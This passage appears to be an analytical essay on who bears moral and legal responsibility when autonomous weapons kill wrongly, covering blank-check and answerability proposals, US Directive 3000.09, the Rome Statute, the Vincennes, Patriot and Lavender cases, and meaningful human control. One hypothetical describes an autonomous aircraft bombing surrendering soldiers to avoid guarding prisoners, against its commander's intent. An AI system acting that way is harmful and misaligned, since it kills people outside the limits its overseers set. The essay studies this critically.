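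Having the machine work with a person doesn't remove the problem either. Sparrow considered a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the computer's classification, much as the captains near the Vincennes relied on the Aegis system. If the icon is wrong, it may be no fairer to blame the pilot than to blame the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon.

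### Signing a blank check

Champagne and Tonkens accept that the aircraft's designers have no control over what it chooses and that the aircraft can't be punished. But they propose that a person of high rank, such as a president or general, should volunteer in advance to take responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because the person doesn't know what consequences she will face. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, and she would get the praise as well as the blame.

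They compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct by taking command, even if nothing she did led to it. They think her consent makes the arrangement fair, whereas simply picking an officer to blame after the bombing would be unfair. They don't endorse using autonomous weapons, and they think nobody should deploy them if nobody will sign.

The proposal separates the commitment part of the decision from the logic part. A person who can care about the result binds herself to answer for it, and months later the aircraft works out what to attack. Even someone who thinks machines can never commit to anything could therefore accept the proposal.

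But it's doubtful that accepting blame can make someone blameworthy. Suppose a mother offers to go to prison in place of her son, who has robbed a bank. Even if a court accepted the offer, she wouldn't have robbed the bank, and it would be a mistake to feel about her as we feel about a robber. Blaming people normally implies that they did something wrong without a good excuse, so whether we can blame the general depends on what she did, not on whether she signed.

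A person can be liable without being to blame. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan, for example, has to pay if the friend defaults. The general could likewise agree to pay compensation, resign or lose her pension if the aircraft commits an atrocity. Prison is harder to justify, because a sentence for a war crime also condemns the person who receives it. Legal systems punish some people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, such as selling food that turns out to be contaminated.

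Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the general knew the terms and was free to refuse. This answers the complaint that the arrangement was forced on her, but it doesn't show that she deserves to be called a war criminal. The relatives also might not want her in prison if they understood that she was there as a guarantor.

Signing doesn't make the general guilty of the bombing, but it may still lead to blame indirectly. Before signing, a sensible general would ask how the aircraft performed in tests and who could recall it. Once she has signed, it is her job to keep asking. If she then ignores a report that the aircraft fired on people with their hands up, she is to blame for neglecting a duty she might not otherwise have had.

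### Taking on an obligation to answer

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks people can take on responsibility, but not blame, by an act of will. He relies on an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but something would be badly wrong with him if he told the parents so and drove off. In a book on the puzzles this case raises, Kiener (2025) argues for "strict moral answerability", meaning that a person can owe others an answer without having been at fault.

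Kiener compares taking responsibility to making a promise, since in both cases a person creates an obligation by declaring that she has it. A commander who took responsibility would owe the relatives an explanation and probably an apology, and would have to try to prevent another attack. Unlike the blank check, taking responsibility can happen after the bombing as well as before. Only someone involved in building or using the aircraft can do it, because an apology from a stranger would only insult the relatives.

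This avoids the trouble with blame, because the commander can apologise and explain without pretending that she committed a crime. But she might not volunteer to do so. An army could make answerability a condition of command, as Champagne and Tonkens would do with blame. This would be easier to justify than their proposal, because she would risk some painful conversations rather than a prison sentence.

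She could give the relatives an answer about her decision to use the aircraft: why she sent it to the valley, what she knew about the 2%, and why she thought the risk acceptable. If the aircraft kept good records, she could also report that it had bombed the column to avoid having to guard prisoners. But that was never her reason and she couldn't defend it, so she could give them only an explanation of the decision to kill.

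This is less than Sparrow asked for. It may be about as much as the victims' relatives get when a human soldier commits an atrocity and dies before trial. His commander can explain why she sent him, but she can't answer in his place. But an army that uses autonomous weapons knows beforehand that it will never be able to offer more.

### Committing to what no one can foresee

Under the blank check, a commander commits herself to consequences that nobody can list. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes specifying more of what she commits to. Devitt models the proposal on the advance care directive, in which a patient writes down which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide for herself. In an "advance control directive", people with the authority to do so would set out what an autonomous system may do. They would work this out before anyone activates the system,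 when they have time to think and consult experts.

Devitt is mainly concerned with systems that are too fast, too slow or too numerous for anyone to supervise as they act. A system that answers cyberattacks in a fraction of a second could first run slowly in a simulation, so that its commanders could consider each decision. An underwater drone's months-long patrol could be simulated at high speed, so that its commanders wouldn't get bored and miss the important moments. The commanders would need to know the system well before they committed themselves to using it.

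The medical comparison is imperfect. A patient's directive mostly concerns her own body, whereas a commander's concerns people who haven't agreed to anything. Doctors can also use common-sense judgment to interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens. If a commander's directive doesn't cover enemy soldiers waving a white sheet from inside a moving truck, the aircraft has to respond without that judgment.

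Devitt accepts that a person isn't morally responsible for something she couldn't have foreseen, and leaves open whether autonomous systems will be predictable enough. So a directive can make a commander responsible for the risks she studied, including the 2%. It does much less to make her responsible for behaviour that never appeared in the simulations, which was Matthias's original worry. A blank check covers that behaviour, but only by making the commander liable for something she couldn't have prevented.

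Marriage and adoption suggest a reply to the possible objection that no one can sincerely commit to acts she can't foresee. Adoptive parents don't know whether their child will be ill, or will one day set fire to a neighbour's shed. They commit themselves to apologising and dealing with the damage if that happens, but not to approving of the fire. They can mean this without having imagined a fire.

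A commander can't adopt an autonomous aircraft's bombing of surrendering soldiers as her own act, because she would have forbidden it if she had known. But she can sincerely adopt the decision to use the aircraft and the duty to answer for what follows. If she is sincere, she will ground the aircraft after the first unlawful attack until she knows what went wrong, even if that means losing the valley. A general who signs only because everyone in her post signs, and who never expects to hear about it again, is still bound, just like the swindler who promised the antibiotics. The relatives of the dead could hold her to her word, but her signature would show little of the respect for the dead that led Sparrow to demand a responsible person.

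Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to stop the development of such weapons. Widespread refusal would be hard to interpret, though. An officer might refuse because she doesn't trust the aircraft, or because she trusts it but doesn't want to go to prison for something she didn't do. It would help to ask her separately whether she would agree to explain the aircraft's actions to the families of the people it killed.

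## How armed forces and the law assign responsibility for automated action

Armed forces usually divide responsibility for an autonomous weapon among officials, engineers, testers, commanders and operators, and hold each group to different rules. Suppose the US Air Force acquires an aircraft that patrols a valley and attacks armoured vehicles without human approval. In its third week it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills nine farm workers on the trailer behind it. Dozens of people made decisions that led to this attack, some years earlier.

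### From the policy to the strike

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

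| Stage | Who commits | What they commit to | Main rules they answer under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Senior defence officials | Having a weapon of this type | Directive 3000.09 and the duty to review new weapons |
| Design | Programme managers and engineers | Limits the aircraft will keep to, and controls an operator can understand | Directive 3000.09 and their contracts |
| Testing | Test officials | The error rates they report | Directive 3000.09 |
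| Deployment | The commander | Sending it to this valley, for these weeks, against these targets | The law of war, including command responsibility |
| Activation | The operator | Switching it on within the commander's limits | The law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement |
| Strike | Nobody, unless someone is watching and can stop it | Nothing new | State responsibility for the result |

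Three senior officials have to approve the aircraft before formal development starts, and three have to approve it again before any unit receives it. They approve a type of weapon and may never hear of the valley. Government lawyers also review whether the weapon is legal. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a similar review from the states that have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined it.

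The engineers have to build an aircraft that its operators can understand and specialists can audit. If it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator. The second requirement wouldn't have saved the farm workers, because the tractor was in the intended area at the intended time.

The testers then have to try the aircraft in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If they report that one attack in 50 hits a civilian vehicle, they vouch for that figure, and everyone after them relies on it. The senior officials must also approve any later version with substantially different algorithms or targets. This requirement partly answers Matthias's worry about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, if somebody notices how much the machine has changed.

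Some of the Pentagon's AI systems may go unmonitored once they are in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. These answers suggest that the commitments in the table's second and third rows can be weak in practice. They aren't evidence of broken rules, because some of the projects were at an early stage and the principles come from a 2021 memo that doesn't have the force of an instruction.

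The commander and the operator must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, which requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The commander could find out when people farm the valley, then ground the aircraft during those hours. The operator has less information. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where.

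Each of these people committed to something general, such as a design or a patrol, much like the naval officers who set a firing threshold before their ship sails. Nobody committed to the attack on the tractor, so whether anyone can be held responsible for it depends on how far the law counts these general commitments.

### What the law can charge them with

Legal responsibility is easiest to assign to the state. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders, under both the 1977 protocol and the general rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. The people who sent the aircraft belong to those forces, so the state is responsible whether or not the aircraft is an agent.

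But a state owes reparation only if it broke a rule. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the aircraft still mistook a tractor for a tank, there may have been no breach, and the United States might owe the families nothing. The families also usually can't bring an international claim themselves, so their government has to do it for them.

Criminal liability depends on what a particular person had in mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander didn't mean to kill farm workers, and she thought each attack would probably hit a military vehicle.

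A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die, because if one attack in 50 hits a civilian vehicle, at least one such mistake is practically certain over 500 attacks. But the same reasoning would imply that any general with 100,000 soldiers intends the crimes some of them will almost certainly commit, and nobody thinks that. The war crime of attacking civilians also requires someone to direct an attack at them, which the commander did not do.

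Some courts have been less demanding. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. A court that followed that ruling would be more likely to convict a commander who sent out the aircraft without reading the test results.

Intent can be clear even when a machine chooses the target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. According to the investigation, operators directed the drone to the station, and onboard software then picked a specific target there, probably the propane tanks. If the operators knew that the station was civilian and had no military use, they intended to attack a civilian place, and the software's choice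 of the tanks would hardly excuse them.

### A commander without a subordinate

Command responsibility looks like a better way to reach the commander in the valley, because it doesn't require her to have intended the crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for her forces' crimes if four things are true:

- She had effective command and control of the forces.
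- She knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crimes or about to.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them for prosecution.
- The crimes resulted from her failure to control the forces properly.

"Should have known" is a much lower standard of fault than intent. A commander who ignored a folder of complaints about attacks on tractors would probably meet it.

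But Article 28 concerns crimes that other people commit. It refers to the "forces" under military commanders and the "subordinates" of civilian superiors, and both terms refer to people who could be tried. The aircraft has no intent, so it legally committed no crime for the commander to answer for. She also could not report it to a prosecutor. Judges could stretch the word "forces" to cover machines, but the Rome Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy.

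The article still applies when there is a guilty person between the commander and the machine. Suppose an operator deliberately sends the aircraft over a market, and the commander finds out and does nothing. The operator has committed a crime, and the commander can be held responsible for it. Even then, a conviction is hard to get. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, partly because they thought the trial judges had misjudged what he could reasonably have done.

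The gap is therefore narrower than people sometimes suggest, and it mainly concerns carelessness. If everyone from the minister to the operator acted in good faith but some were careless, international criminal law will probably convict no one. This is already true without autonomous weapons. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which they had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. Its regional commander explained that people usually reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts.

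### Two air defence systems

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation of the USS Vincennes, found that the Aegis system's data were accurate, which complicates the idea that the crew trusted a machine too much. The recordings showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time, reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code. Fogarty attributed this to stress and to an expectation of attack so strong that they unconsciously fitted the data to it. The system's design didn't help, since the large displays in front of the captain didn't show altitude and he had to rely on what people called out.

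Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch of two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The Pentagon punished no one for the 290 deaths, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command of the ship. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

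Rogers's order was a commitment by any reasonable test. He could have held fire, he understood what he was ordering, and he said afterwards that he would carry the burden for the rest of his life. But his commitment didn't make the decision a good one, and a person who simply believed the computer would have done better. His superiors also didn't punish him. Even when a fully committed person makes a decision, the families can be left with nobody accountable if his superiors choose to excuse him.

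On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its computer had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

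In both cases people fired after the computer had misclassified the aircraft. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that they had been trained to react quickly and "to trust the Patriot system". It also criticised the computer's criteria for recognising missiles. The battery was operating without much of its communications equipment, the board noted, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The board thought the computer would probably have changed its classification if the crew had waited. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and wanted operators to have more control. Nobody seems to have faced charges over any of the three deaths.

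The Patriot crews made a decision, since they could have refused to fire. But they responded to the classification on the screen as they had been trained to, so most of the commitment had come earlier, from whoever wrote the criteria and the training.

Directive 3000.09 might not have required senior review of either system. It exempts weapons that defend a ship or a base against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they attack objects such as aircraft and missiles rather than people. It also exempts weapons that attack only the targets a person has selected. There are good reasons to exempt defensive weapons, since a crew under missile attack needs a fast system, and armed forces have used such systems for decades. But that exemption relies on supervision by an operator, the safeguard that failed in 1988 and 2003.

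### Twenty seconds per name

A much larger dispute about human approval concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, told him that in the first weeks of the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it as a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. One officer said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval. The sources also said the army knew from a sample check that the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

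The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that its analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and its own rules.

No official inquiry has settled which version is right. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 33,000 deaths in the war by the time Abraham published, but nobody has established how many of them resulted from Lavender's output. No one appears to have been held to account for its use.

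If Abraham's sources are right, the approvals did very little to catch errors. At 20 seconds each, one officer working 40 hours a week could have approved all 37,000 names in just over five weeks. An error rate of 10% would mean up to 3,700 people wrongly marked. Checking the person's sex would catch only the women among them. If 50 of every 1,000 people wrongly marked were women, the check would miss the other 950.

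Twenty seconds is sometimes enough time to review a decision. An experienced physician can reject a dangerous dose at a glance, but Captain Rogers had several minutes and made the wrong decision. An approval is more than a formality if the approver has information that could change the answer, can refuse without being punished, and expects to explain the decision later. The officers in Abraham's account might have been able to refuse without being punished, but they had almost no information that could have shown the program was wrong.

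An army could test whether its officers check the targets they approve. Airport security managers project images of imaginary weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. An army could similarly add the names of people it knows to be innocent to the target list, with safeguards to prevent a strike, and count how many its officers reject. If they approved nearly all of them, the army would know that their approval was not an effective check. Such a test would be harder to run on a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, though simulators make it possible.

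A formality may still bind the person who performs it, as the swindler's promise did. An officer who approves a target without looking has still approved it. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, so a careless approval breaks a duty. But a court might still be unable to convict the officer, because he believed the target was a militant, and the less he checked, the less evidence there is that he knew otherwise. A law that requires proof of knowledge gives some protection to careless people, and more to those who arranged for them to have no time to check.

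American rules might not cover a program like Lavender, because Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This seems sensible, because under the present definitions software could choose every target in a war without counting as a weapon, as long as a person pressed a button for each strike.

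### The nearest person to blame

That person may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when an automated system as a whole fails. But this protects the technology and its makers, at the operator's expense.

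A 2018 death in Arizona fits the idea fairly well. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers. So an operator can be partly at fault and still receive more blame than she deserves.

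Devitt (2022), in a chapter on civilian deaths, expects that after an incident in war, society will probably punish the operators while the people who built and maintained the system escape punishment. She thinks this would often be unfair, because a soldier whose screen leaves out important facts may lack the knowledge and control that blame requires. She calls such soldiers "cooked apples", decent people whom the armed forces put in positions where they can't act well.

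The military cases support only part of this. Fogarty's investigation traced the Vincennes disaster mainly to the crew's mistakes, which was good for the reputation of an expensive weapon. But nobody on the crew was punished, and the British board attributed the Tornado's loss to the computer, the training and the equipment. In these cases the blame mostly fell on nobody, rather than on the nearest person. Armed forces need people who are willing to fire, so they have a reason to protect their operators that a car company doesn't.

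The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt draws on, gives a better account of what happened. She argues that militaries tend to explain civilian deaths as accidents or the work of a few bad soldiers, and overlook the deaths that their own rules and procedures make likely. Examples would include a rule that lets officers approve a name in 20 seconds, or training that teaches a crew to trust a computer that can't reliably tell a Tornado from a missile. The people who adopt these procedures have time to think and can see the error rates, so an inquiry should call them first.

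### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have tried to prevent such cases by demanding "meaningful human control", meaning that people must keep enough control over a weapon for its effects to be attributable to them. According to Wood (2026), the phrase comes from Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who asked the British government in 2013 to ensure such control "over individual attacks". The group gave little detail about what this control involved.

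Wood objects that some versions of the demand for human control are "bans in disguise". If control requires a person to supervise every attack as it happens, no weapon that operates without supervision could pass, however carefully people prepared it. He agrees that human control is necessary but thinks people can exercise it beforehand, by limiting where a weapon goes, how long it operates and what it may attack.

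Wood's main comparison is with a thermostat. He sets his office to 72°F, and the thermostat then runs the heating without him. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition visits and the room is too cold for him. The thermostat can't know that this is a reason to turn up the heat, but it is still under Wood's control, and if he forgot about his colleague, the failure is his. Wood thinks this holds even if the thermostat can adjust to what he is wearing, and even if he can change its setting only in the morning.

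The comparison works well for a weapon that does what its commander set it to do. If she told the aircraft to attack every vehicle in the valley and forgot about the farm workers, their deaths are her failure, just as the cold room was Wood's. The comparison works less well if she told the aircraft to attack armoured vehicles and it attacked a tractor. A thermostat that read 72°F as 40°F would be broken, and its owner wouldn't control the temperature even after setting it correctly.

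Wood could reply that the limits must be tight enough to make such errors rare or harmless. A two-hour patrol over a valley that everyone has left is under much better control than a three-week patrol over working farms, even if nobody watches either one. That seems right, and it means the same aircraft can be under meaningful control in one place but not in another. It also gives an inquiry specific questions to ask the commander, such as why the limit was three weeks and who told her the farms were empty.

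Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which the person offloads it. A commander extends her will when she knows which missile launchers she wants destroyed and sends a weapon to find them. An officer who lets a program determine who counts as an enemy, and signs the list, seems to offload his will to the program. By this distinction, Lavender as Abraham's sources described it would be under less human control than an unsupervised aircraft with tight limits, even though a person approved each name. Wood notes that people can have a button to press without understanding enough to be in control.

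He assumes throughout that those who build and use the weapons are trying to obey the law, which is fair for his purposes because rules wouldn't restrain people who intend to ignore them. But the reports about Gaza and the Patriot inquiry suggest a more ordinary problem, that well-meaning people let checks weaken under pressure. A limit that a commander sets in advance can weaken too, if extending the patrol by a week takes only a signature.

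The law already requires commanders to take reasonable measures to prevent and suppress violations by their forces, so Miller (2020), whom Devitt quotes, defines meaningful human control as whatever control they need to do that. A commander would have to understand what the aircraft can and can't do. Where there are more civilians, she would also have to restrict it more tightly or have someone supervise it. This would give her a duty concerning the machine itself, which Article 28 doesn't clearly impose.

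### The rules in late 2026

In 2019 a group of government experts meeting under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on eleven guiding principles. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It applies throughout a weapon's life, from development to use. The principle rules out blaming the aircraft for the farm workers' deaths, but it isn't legally binding and doesn't identify who is to blame instead.

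The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should bind states. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach that about 100 countries favoured. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a result.

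The American directive is also unsettled. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but not for whom a weapon kills.

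The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for autonomous warfare is due to begin operating by October 2027. The deadlines she lists cover its commander, career fields and legal powers, but not the directive that sets how much human judgment its weapons must allow.
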